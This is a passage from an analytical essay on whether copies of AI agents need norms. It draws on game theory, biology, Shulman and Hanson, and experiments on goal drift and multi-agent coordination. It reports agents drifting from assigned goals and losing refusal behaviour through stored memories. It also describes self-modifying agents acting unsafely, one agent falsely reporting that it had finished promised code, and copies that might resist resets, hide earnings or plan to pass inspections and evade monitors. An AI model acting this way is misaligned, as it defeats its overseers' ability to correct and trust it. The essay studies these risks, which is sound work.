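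The dispute also matters less before an agent copies itself. Even a causal reasoner that cares about both of its future copies would make itself cooperative first, since this would cause both copies to cooperate.

### Copies that can read each other's code

Selfish agents can avoid the dispute altogether if each can read the other's program before acting. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004), the players don't choose a move themselves. Each gives a computer a program that will choose for them, and each program can compare its own text with the other's. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. A player can submit this program:

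*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program will defect, so neither player can gain by changing programs. Causal reasoners can accept this argument because the text one player submits affects what the other player's program does.

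Tennenholtz proves a more general result for any number of players. Each player has a threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. Programs of this kind can support any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, with or without chance, as long as nobody gets less than their threat point. In the table above, each player's threat point is 1. The programs could make A always cooperate while B tosses a coin. On average A would get 1.5 and B would get 4, yet neither could gain by submitting a different program. So reading each other's code can make agents keep to a deal even when it is unfair.

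Exact copies can easily submit the same program, but the test requires the two texts to match exactly, so a single extra space would fail it. A fork would also fail after its first new experience if its memories counted as part of its program. The players also need assurance that the program they read is the one that will run. In Tennenholtz's model, the computer that runs both programs provides that assurance.

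Unrelated agents can also use the method, since it only requires them to submit the same text. Agents who use it threaten to defect against anyone who departs from a common rule, so the rule resembles an enforced norm that nobody has reason to break. The method therefore gives little support to the idea that selfish copies need no norms.

### Hamilton's rule for copies

Biology may seem to offer a simpler reason for copies to cooperate. J. B. S. Haldane reportedly said he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins (Birch and Okasha 2015). W. D. Hamilton later worked out the general rule that a gene for helping spreads if rb > c, where c is the helper's loss, b the recipient's gain and r their relatedness. Between clones, r is 1, so helping spreads whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

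Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, shows that selection among animals that tend to meet their own type follows the same arithmetic as evidential decision theory. If each type meets only its own, cooperators in the table get 3 each and defectors get 1, so cooperation spreads even if no animal thinks about its twin. This does not show that evidential reasoning is correct, because selection depends on average success, not on what any one animal should do. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* draws an analogy between Hamilton's approach and causal decision theory.

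A relatedness of 1 also does not always produce the same behaviour as a shared goal. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) compares two quantities that an animal might seem to be maximising. When relatedness is 1, the first is the sum of both players' payoffs, which copies with a shared goal would maximise. The second is the payoff a player would get if its partner acted as it does, which a superrational player would maximise. Maximising either quantity leads to the same behaviour if the effects of helping do not depend on what the partner does. Otherwise the behaviours can differ, and selection then follows the second quantity.

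In one of Skyrms's examples, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, but a lone defector gets 7 while its partner gets 1. Two copies with a shared goal would want exactly one of them to defect, because that gives the highest total, 8. But among clones that always play the same strategy, selection favours cooperation, which gives a total of only 6. To reach 8, identical copies would need a way to choose different roles.

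Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found a similar pattern in the evolution of preferences. In their model, evolution favours people who give some weight to their own payoff and some to doing what would be right if everyone did the same. The weight on doing what would be right is greater when people meet others like themselves more often. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the main result and a way to repair the result, but finds that it fails if players can randomise.

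Two copies of a designed agent will not necessarily help each other. Hamilton's rule concerns traits that spread through inheritance and selection, while developers give an AI agent its goals through training and instructions. Two copies of a bidding agent are as alike as any clones, but they will bid against each other if their instructions are to win the same auction for different clients.

Relatedness (r) in the rule also measures how often helpers are paired with each other, not how alike two agents are. Okasha and Martens define it as the chance that a helper's partner is a helper, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is one. If a million copies of a helpful agent meet other agents at random in a large market, r is zero, and helping brings those copies no advantage.

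Selection could affect designed agents if operators copied the successful ones and the new copies inherited any changes. The outcome would depend on how operators measured success. Suppose one fork in a cooperative group begins to defect and earns 5 from each partner instead of 3. An operator who keeps the individual with the highest earnings will select the defector, while one who compares the total earnings of groups will select the cooperators. Shulman's argument relies on the second kind of competition, between lineages.

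### Norms between lineages only

If copies keep a shared goal, they have little use for fairness among themselves. They don't care which of them holds what they have produced, so they can put it wherever it best serves that goal, and no copy needs the option of leaving to protect its share.

Copies that share one goal have little use for blame. When a copy makes a serious mistake, the others have reason to find out what went wrong and correct the saved state. But threatening to shun the copy would not make it try harder, because it already wanted to succeed. Its record might still help the group decide which fork should get the next job, as evidence of skill, but the group would not need the record to keep the copy honest.

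Trust remains a problem between lineages. Shulman imagines two hostile states, each governed by copies from a different superorganism, that want to limit a dangerous technology. They could send joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, any of whom could raise the alarm. The inspectors' messages would be short and public so that they could not contain hidden codes. The inspectors would also be regularly returned to their saved states so that they could not use what they had seen to help an attack.

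Threats against individual members would do little to deter a superorganism. Shulman considers a nuclear strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. For self-interested individuals this would be a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies on captured hardware. To deter it, an opponent would have to threaten its goal, or the saved states and computers it needs to pursue that goal.

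## The case that copies drift apart and need norms

Shulman would keep copies loyal by deleting each one before experience changed its values and starting a fresh one in its place. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that this would sacrifice too much useful learning. He expects copies to grow apart and to live under rules much like those people already have.

### Hanson's reply to Shulman

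Hanson accepts that copies trained for the same job will agree on values more easily and so coordinate a little better, but doubts that this will extend to very large groups. Successful systems tend to share values closely in small units and loosely in large ones. The parts of one animal's brain share values more closely than the members of its family or species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. If sharing values became easier, Hanson would expect united groups to grow somewhat, but not to take over a civilisation. However, this pattern comes from animals and people, who cannot copy their minds, so it is weak evidence about agents that can.

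Hanson makes a better argument, doubting that anyone could neatly separate values from the rest of a large mind. He takes Shulman to be picturing values as a small file, so that installing the same file in a million copies is as easy as installing a million different ones. But when parts of a system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting those changes could take a lot of work.

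Resets avoid the problem but erase the adaptations. If one copy learns tax law and another learns plumbing, there may be no way to merge what they know into a single saved state. A group that restarts everyone from one state must choose the copy that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson is also sceptical of selecting copies for extreme loyalty, because evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams and pushing further would probably damage something else, such as mental agility.

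Hanson would rely on property rights, contracts and trade instead. A copy could agree, before its creation, to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Copies would need property rights in any case, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings within a lineage would add little expense. A lineage could therefore apply the rules its copies already follow with strangers instead of inventing norms for its own members.

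### Copy clans

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes an economy in which brain emulations do most of the work. All the copies of one original form a clan. Members trust each other more than people trust their families or identical twins, and the clan borrows money, negotiates wages and answers for damage as a unit. Many copies exist only for a short task or a single working day. Using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from the work. Hanson raised the same trade-off against Shulman.

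Longer-lived copies grow apart through their work. Emulations in the same team usually start and retire together, and they spend most of their social lives with each other. Because they feel secure in their clan, they focus on identifying with their job and teammates. Newly copied teams soon develop their own cultures, and advice from their clan becomes less useful to them because it draws on the experience of similar copies.

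Hanson therefore expects that clans would need rules to stop members from arguing or competing, and that members would even avoid meeting directly, because copies bond better when they rarely meet. Firms and cities would need rules to guard against clan favouritism, since a copy in a position of trust might favour its own clan. Hanson thinks this would be a worse problem than family nepotism is today. The book's chapter *Rules* adds that in such a competitive world, weak law enforcement would select for people who cheat their way to apparent success.

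These predictions rest on human psychology, which emulations would inherit. An AI agent that is not based on a human brain might not mind meeting or arguing with its copies. But copies of any kind would still learn different things in different jobs.

### Why copies diverge

Copies can diverge because they remember different events or receive different instructions or rewards. They can also diverge when someone modifies one of them, when one modifies itself, or when an outsider manipulates one.

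*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) describes a simulation in which five identical agents diverged through experience alone. They started with no preference among four dispositions. One became impulsive by step 7, another became calm at around step 75, and a third changed twice before settling on pessimism at step 508. The design includes a feedback loop that strengthens any disposition an agent begins to show, so the result shows that small differences can grow, not that they usually do. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence that behaviour transfers with memory. In that study, fifty language-model agents talked freely with no assigned goal. When the researchers swapped the memories and conversation records of two agents, the transferred material shaped how each behaved from then on.

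Some of these changes do not call for norms. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes drift in what an agent knows, such as when it loses details by repeatedly summarising its notes, from drift in its working methods and in its goals. A copy that has garbled a fact still shares the other copies' goals, and they can correct the mistake. Copies have conflicts to settle only if their goals have changed or were selfish from the start.

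Restarting a copy from a saved state removes the memories and modifications it has acquired since the save, but not differences in instructions or rewards, because the operator will give the replacement the same job. A fork that sells insurance on commission, for example, will be under the same pressure after every reset. A reset also leaves in place anything that was already in the saved state, and anything in an outside memory store that the new copy reads. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that attackers can exploit this by planting memories that lie dormant until a later session. Even after a thorough reset, a copy remains vulnerable to the same attack because it has forgotten the first attempt.

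### What experiments have measured

Much of the research on language-model agents concerns goal drift, in which an agent departs from the goal in its standing instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then used emails and news stories to push it towards the other goal. In each of 20 random variations, they compared the share of money the agent put into stocks that suited its assigned goal with and without this pressure, and scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When the instructions merely stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling the agent to ignore the competing goal removed most of the drift.

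In a harder version, the researchers told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then go back to cutting emissions. Three of the four models drifted substantially, more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. The fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The length of the record did not seem to be the main cause of drift, since most drift scores fell when the researchers replaced the first phase with filler of the same length. Drift rose as nonsense accumulated in a test that replaced only the agent's own replies. The agents seem to have been imitating their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

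In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the basic test on several newer models, from 2025, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then gave each model the full record of GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, and had it continue from there. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. When the record also included a planned change of goal after 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. Most models did better in a simulated emergency room, where their instructions were to put insured patients first, so the effect depends on the task.

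This finding weakens the case for resets, because a replacement often needs to know where its predecessor stopped, and if it reads the full record, it may also pick up its predecessor's drift. Repeated runs of the same model also varied widely after a takeover, which suggests that copies under similar pressure would not all change by the same amount.

Agents with lasting memory can change without anyone pressing them to. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of software problems and save summaries of its strategies, while its weights stayed the same. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the summaries in view. This supports Hanson's doubts about a separate file of values, since notes about solving software problems changed what the agent was willing to do. Shao and colleagues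 also tested models trained on tasks the models had generated themselves. These models became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the two tracked through training. Undoing that kind of change requires restoring the old weights as well as clearing the memory.

Stored preferences can also affect unrelated work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of traits such as thrift or impatience, then assigned them professional tasks in which those traits should not have mattered. The agents chose worse tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined their 105 scenarios to bring out the problem, so it is probably less common in ordinary use.

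The experiment closest to a test of forking is *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026). It used three recent models to compare personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with assistants that could not. The self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of later tasks, against 35.7% for the others, but they behaved unsafely in 43.9% of cases, while the others never did. The safety comparison is misleading because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the unmodified agent stayed safe. Across all 3,435 attempts that each type of agent made during the search, the self-modifying agents behaved unsafely 1,105 times (32%) and the others 833 times (24%). These figures give a fairer comparison, though they still come from a search for failures.

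In one case, an agent built a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. A copy that leaks a medical record because of such a tool may still have the same goals as the other copies. The experiments with persistent memory therefore show that copies' behavior can change quickly, but they are weaker evidence that copies develop different goals.

### Resets, monitoring and exclusion

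None of these experiments gives a rate of drift per day, so the rate in the following example is only an illustration. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of drifting on any day, independently of the others, and never drifts back. After 30 days, the share that has drifted is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26,

or about 260 copies in every 1,000. If the operator restarts every copy each morning, only about 10 in 1,000 will have drifted by the evening. But no copy will ever have more than a day's experience.

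Whether to reset copies daily depends on how much that experience is worth. Suppose a fresh copy earns 100 a day, and each day it remembers adds 1. Copies that restart every 30 days earn an average of 114.5 a day, and 14% of them have drifted on an average evening. Copies that restart daily earn 100, and 1% have drifted. The 30-day interval is better only if a drifted copy does less than about 111 of damage a day, which is the extra 14.5 in earnings divided by the extra 13 percentage points of drift. An operator of translation agents might accept the extra drift, but one whose agents controlled bank accounts probably would not.

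Monitoring can preserve more experience, because the operator restarts only the copies that fail a check. Das and colleagues built a monitor that looks for signs of danger in an agent's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (10%). If a daily check caught drifted copies at the same rate, about 1.4% of copies would be drifted at the end of an average day, close to the 1% under daily resets. But if the check also wrongly flagged a tenth of the loyal copies each day, a loyal copy would last only about ten days. The monitor also caught only 55% of harmful outputs when the agents had modified their tools, because the fault could be in the tool while the reasoning looked harmless.

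Exclusion can be milder than deletion. The other copies could stop sharing passwords with a suspect, or stop giving it work, until someone had investigated. A false alarm would then waste a few hours instead of a month's learning. Hanson suggests making inspections less intrusive by letting a short-lived police copy read private information and report only the violations it finds.

The checks are maintenance when an outside operator carries them out, and they become norms only when the copies hold each other to the rules. The argument from drift therefore supports monitoring more strongly than it supports norms, at least while someone outside the lineage can do the monitoring.

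The calculation also assumes that copies drift independently. One faulty update could change every copy on the same day, including the inspectors. If the fault got into the saved state, each reset would reinstall it.

### Policing among clones

Ants and human bodies show that enforcement can be necessary even among near-identical relatives. Colonies of the ant *Cerapachys biroi* have no queen, and all the workers can lay eggs without mating. Nestmates have an average relatedness of 0.99, so Hamilton's rule predicts almost no conflict over who reproduces. Yet the ants regularly drag a nestmate outside, pin it down, and bite and sting it for hours or days, often until it dies.

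In *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* (2013), Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues monitored 11 colonies for 13 months to find out why ants in a clonal species attack some of their nestmates. A colony alternates between an 18-day egg-laying phase and a 16-day phase of foraging for the larvae. The presence of larvae normally shuts down the adults' ovaries, but a few ants do not respond. Of the 201 victims examined, 92.5% belonged to a highly fertile type that makes up only about 5% of a normal colony. About 85% of the attacks whose timing was noted came during the foraging phase, when no ant should have been laying. A follow-up, *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013), concluded that the ants react to a nestmate's faulty physiology and not simply to its active ovaries.

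Genetic tests in eight colonies found no difference between attackers and victims. Teseo and colleagues estimate that between 0.09% and 0.9% of ants are attacked, which is too many for mutations to explain. They think most victims have the same genes as their nestmates but express them differently. Although the victims do not belong to a rival lineage with interests of its own, they are a threat because eggs laid at the wrong time would disrupt the cycle the whole colony depends on.

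The same researchers compare the attacks to the way an immune system finds and kills cancer cells. *Cancer*, an ecological account of the disease, explains that body cells normally give up their own reproduction to help pass on the genes they share. *Principles of cooperation across systems* lists five ways cancer cells stop cooperating: they multiply without limit, fail to die when they should, stop doing their special jobs, take more than their share of resources and damage their surroundings. It also suggests that cells in advanced cancers may begin to cooperate again, this time with each other against the body. Cells may leave uncooperative clusters and stay in cooperative ones, which is a simple form of partner choice. If drifted copies could find each other in the same way, a lineage might face an organised faction instead of scattered defectors.

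Bodies also have something like a reset, because most animals, including these ants, begin as a single egg cell, which leaves behind any cancer elsewhere in the parent's body. A few cancers, including one in Tasmanian devils, survive by spreading directly from one animal to another. Drift that passes from agent to agent through a shared record could similarly survive resets.

The comparison has limits. Cancer is dangerous mainly because its cells multiply, so one defective cell can become billions. A drifted software agent remains one agent unless it can start copies of itself, write to a memory that others read, or persuade an operator to copy it. Software is also easier to inspect in some respects. An operator can compare two sets of weights exactly and restore a file from last week, which no immune system can do. However, finding a change in a copy's memory does not tell the operator what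 the change will lead the copy to do, and an intelligent agent that knows about the inspections can plan how to pass them.

The ants also have less in common than two fresh copies do. They have the same genes but grew up separately and may have developed differently, so they are more like two agents that run on the same model with different histories. Neither ants nor immune cells need to understand a rule or expect others to obey it. Both examples show that near-identical relatives can need enforcement, but this kind of enforcement does not require norms.

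### Enforcing an agreement to be reset

Copies could try to avoid all this by agreeing in advance to resets or deletion. Shulman and Hanson both rely on such agreements. But as long as a copy keeps its original goal, it will accept a reset whenever that serves the goal, with or without an agreement. The agreement is needed for a copy whose goal has changed, and that copy may no longer care what it agreed to.

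The simplest enforcer is whoever controls the hardware. An operator can set a timer that ends each copy after a day, and the timer works even if the copy's wants have changed, so no norms are necessary. This stops working if a copy can move to another computer or pay someone else to run it. Under Hanson's scheme, in which a copy ends when its money runs out, a copy that wanted to live longer would have a reason to steal or hide its earnings. The agreement would then depend on the general enforcement of property rights. Hanson points out that archived copies can help establish what someone knew and intended, so a court would at least have good evidence.

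Hanson also describes a deterrent that might work on copies whose goals have changed. Emulations would agree to occasional simulations that they could not tell from reality. A copy with an unexpected chance to escape would then suspect a test and behave loyally. The deterrent works only if the copy still fears the penalty for disloyalty and the simulations are good enough to fool it.

If nobody outside the lineage can enforce the agreement, the other copies have to. They must know which copies are overdue for a reset, recognise those copies under any name, and refuse to work with them or to hide them. Copies that do this have a norm in the full sense, and they need identifiers and records of conduct, much as strangers do.

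Copies can exclude a drifted copy only if enough of them are still loyal. Suppose five copies vote on whether to exclude a suspect, and each has a 26% chance of having drifted. The chance that at least three have drifted is about 11%. If the five restart every day and the chance for each is 1%, the figure falls to about one in 100,000. A lineage could therefore let its workers keep their memories and reset only the inspectors, whose experience may be less useful. But the inspectors would then start each day knowing nothing about the copies they judge, so they would depend on records kept by others, which a drifted copy would have reason to alter.

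## How well copies of current models coordinate

Copies that still share a goal can fail to coordinate. Suppose two copies of an agent have two jobs, A and B, and can't talk to each other. If both reason in the same fixed way from the same information, they will choose the same job and leave the other undone. If each tosses a coin, they will choose different jobs half the time. A rule such as "the copy with the lower number does A" works every time, but the copies have to differ in some way the rule can use, such as a number, location or starting time.

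Random choice works less well in larger groups. Four copies can choose among four jobs in 4⁴ = 256 ways, and only 24 of these give every copy its own job, so random choice separates them about 9% of the time. With sixteen copies and sixteen jobs, the chance is about one in 900,000. Even so, four copies choosing at random would cover 2.7 of the four jobs on average. Copies that notice a collision can also try again, and two copies tossing coins need two attempts on average.

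### Games without communication

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies that could not talk to each other. Thirteen models played about 53,000 single-round games. The researchers told each model that the other players were running the same model, showed it the payoffs and instructed it to maximise its own reward. The study therefore tested selfish copies, although the players' interests coincided in some of the games.

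A score of 1 means that the players reached the highest possible total payoff, and −1 means the lowest. A score of 0 means that they matched the total payoff of the worst equilibrium where all players use the same strategy. In the example with two jobs, copies that always collide would score −1, copies that toss coins would score 0, and copies with a working rule would score 1.

Two of the models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their developers' servers. The other eleven are small models with published weights. Gemini reached the best possible total in five of the seven types of two-player game. The table gives the scores for GPT-5.6 Luna and the small models.

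| Game | What the players face | GPT-5.6 Luna | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Both gain by choosing the same action | 0.86 to 1.00 | Two came close to the large models |
| Stag hunt | Joint cooperation pays most, but a safe choice guarantees something | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 for the same two |
| Public goods | Both benefit from contributions, but contributing is a private loss | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for the same two |
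| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting, but both lose if both do | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Chicken | Each prefers to hold firm, but it is worst if both do | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, mostly near 0 |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but on different actions | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, with one at −0.88 |
| Anti-coordination | Both gain by choosing different actions | 0.86 to 1.00 | Several below −0.5 |

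Scores stayed about the same as the number of actions rose from two to ten, and among the small models, larger ones did not consistently score higher. The type of game mattered much more. Many small models did well when copies had to choose the same action and badly when they had to choose different ones, as one would expect if two copies tend to favor the same action.

The positive scores in the prisoner's dilemma are weak evidence of coordination, because any willingness to cooperate raises the score, whether or not it has anything to do with the partner. With Hofstadter's payoffs, two players who each toss a coin get an average total of 4.5. Mutual defection gives a total of 2 and mutual cooperation gives 6, so if those are scored as 0 and 1, the coin-tossers would score about 0.63. Most of the small models did no better.

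The high scores in anti-coordination are more informative. If two copies each choose A with the same probability p, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Identical strategies therefore can't beat a score of 0 in the simplest game of this kind, so GPT-5.6 Luna must have used some difference between the two players. Sinishaw and colleagues write in their discussion that the copies had no player number to break the tie. But they also write, in describing their method, that they queried the models as Players 1 and 2, and those labels are enough for a rule that assigns each player a different choice. The small models that scored below −0.5 apparently had the same labels and failed to use them.

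Sinishaw and colleagues told every model in every game that its partner was a copy of itself, so the results don't show whether this affected how the models played. Testing that would require a second set of games in which the models believed their partner was not a copy. A model that cooperates with everyone would get the same score in both sets.

The researchers also ran games between two teams of two or three copies each, but they left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna because of the expense. With two actions to choose from, most of the small models scored below zero in three of the six types of game, and only DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did fairly well across most types. With three actions, almost every score fell below zero, except in a game that rewards both teams if each gets enough members to choose a certain action. There the same two models scored 0.21 and 0.24, down from as much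 as 0.59 with two actions. These results show that groups are harder than pairs for small models, but they are little evidence of how groups of the strongest models would do, since those models did much better than the small ones in pairs.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

An older experiment, *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), did include the missing comparison. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing a model with their own name. In each of the game's 20 rounds, each player receives 10 points and puts any number of them into a common pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players divide it equally. With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each of them.

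In theory, a copy that cares about the total should contribute all 10 points whoever its partner is. A selfish copy that reasons superrationally should also contribute all 10 when it plays with itself, because both players then get 16 points a round instead of 10. Learning that the partner is a copy should therefore greatly change what the selfish agent contributes, but not what the other agent does.

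In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, so no model faced itself, even when the researchers told it that it did. Being told this changed average contributions by at most about 4 points. Models instructed to maximise their own payoff mostly gave more when told this, which partly fits the superrational prediction. But models instructed to put collective welfare first often gave less, by up to 3 points, which fits neither theory. Llama 4 followed no clear pattern.

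The effect also depended on the wording. When the researchers rephrased the instructions, stopped asking for reasoning and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, the largest average change fell to about 1.3 points. The repetition may have caused part of the original effect. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4's output included a complaint that this was the seventh reminder of the rules and of who its opponent was.

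The third study used four real copies of one model. Claude Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction gave up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, whereas it had mostly given less in the two-player games. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 also gave up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 gave less. GPT-4o showed no significant change.

Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of facing a copy. Long and Teplica never told a model that it was playing some other named model, so any name might have had a similar effect. The models also may not always have recognised themselves. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 remarked that an opponent called "Claude Sonnet 4" was presumably another AI and might think differently from a human. The models of 2025 seem to have had no stable policy towards their own copies. The two large models in the newer games may have one, but nobody has run the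 comparison on them.

### Similar habits without recognition

Copies can also do well together simply because they behave alike. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most repeated for ten rounds. Sixteen of the models, mainly cheaper ones, played both against copies of themselves and against each other. The instructions mentioned only "another player". Most of these models cooperated with other models about as much as with their own copies, or somewhat less.

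A model that did not know it was facing a copy could react only to the copy's moves. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, cooperated 68.5% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5.1% of the time after its partner had defected. Two players with this habit can keep cooperating for a while, but either will soon stop cooperating with a defector. Selfish copies benefit from being alike only if they share a tendency to cooperate. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated. If two copies of it keep to this habit in the prisoner's dilemma, they will get about 1 point each per round when they could have had 3.

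Successive models from one developer can also behave differently. Affonso found that GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3% of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 6.3%. If an operator upgraded half of its agents, the old and new ones might no longer work well together.

Similar habits are most useful when the players only have to match. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham had answered in earlier experiments. In one version, a player scored only if it chose the same answer as a partner it could not contact. They measured success as the chance that two answers picked at random match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options gives 5.

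On the Amsterdam questions, people who were trying to match scored 1.85, three versions of Llama together scored 2.24, and two versions of Qwen scored 1.92. On the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, Llama 2.50 and Qwen 2.14. Models from the same family matched each other better than models from different families did, because their answers varied less. The researchers told the models only that the partner was "another LLM", so this advantage did not depend on recognising a model from the same family.

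The models often failed to coordinate when they used a rule that depended on how the question was presented. Many chose the first option in the list, reasoning that another model would do the same. That works if both lists are in the same order, but the researchers shuffled them. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match each other mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever came first. When the researchers advised the models to choose the option least like the others, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, because that rule didn't depend on the order of the list.

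More reasoning didn't help. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often wrote long arguments and then took the first option anyway. When the researchers asked it to choose a year as a person from Nottingham would, it often picked 1978, when the local football club won the league, although 2000 was the obvious odd one out because the other four options were 1978 to 1981. A reason like the football title is of little use for coordination unless the partner thinks of it too.

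### Teams that write software

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents that can talk to each other divide a job, using 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents running the same model had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same lines of code. The agents worked on separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. They succeeded if their combined changes passed the tests for both features.

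Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that did both jobs. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced clashes over the same lines of code but didn't significantly improve their success rate. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. In one case, the agents carefully divided up the lines but never discussed what values their code should use. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one agent renames a data field while another writes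 code that relies on the old name. Each agent's work looks correct on its own, and the fault appears only when somebody combines them.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner were doing nothing. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the combined program.

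These agents had nothing to gain by breaking their promises, whereas a broken promise between humans often suggests a conflict of interest. Punishing the agents would therefore have been pointless. The researchers recommend promises that the partner can check, for instance by pasting the promised code into a message. In rare cases, successful pairs did something like this without being told to. They confirmed who would do which part, divided the file by exact line numbers, or agreed on one of several fully described plans before starting.

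These models were from 2025, and each worked in a separate copy of the program, unable to see the other's changes. A larger project with a newer model and a shared store of code went much better. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can execute. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

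The agents had no manager and could not message each other. To claim a job, an agent locked it by writing a small text file named after the job in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the software that stored the code accepted the first claim and made the second agent choose another job.

Locks worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. They stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because compiling it was a single job. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 was no better than having one. Carlini solved this by changing the task. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with an existing, reliable compiler and only a random selection with Claude's, so different agents met different bugs.

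Carlini also gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicated code, another worked on the compiler's speed, another criticised the design and another wrote documentation. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke existing code. The agents did the programming, but a human designed the locks, roles and tests that kept them from interfering with each other's work.

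Larger teams have used more hierarchy. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, an AI programming tools company, in which hundreds of agents worked on one project and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin's team at first thought that planning ahead would be too rigid. According to Willison (2026), the team ended up with planners and sub-planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents mostly stayed on task for days.

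These projects show that agents running one model can do a great deal together. None of them compared copies with different models of equal ability, so they don't show that copies coordinate better. They also relied on rules from outside, which leaves open whether copies could develop such rules themselves.

### Conventions and norms

Copies of current models can coordinate in at least one simple setting. Ashery and colleagues (2025) had agents running the same model meet in random pairs and choose a name from a list, with a reward if both chose the same one. Each agent could remember only its own recent meetings, and nobody announced a rule. The whole population still came to use one name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents showed no preference at the start, and a small group that kept using another name could convert everyone else.

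Affonso cites this work as evidence that populations of language models develop conventions "analogous to human norms". But conventions and norms solve different problems. Once everyone else uses a certain name, an agent that uses another one only loses its own reward. People follow such conventions, like driving on the right, because others do, so the conventions survive without disapproval or exclusion. A selfish player gains by breaking a norm against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so that norm needs enforcement or some other reason to comply.

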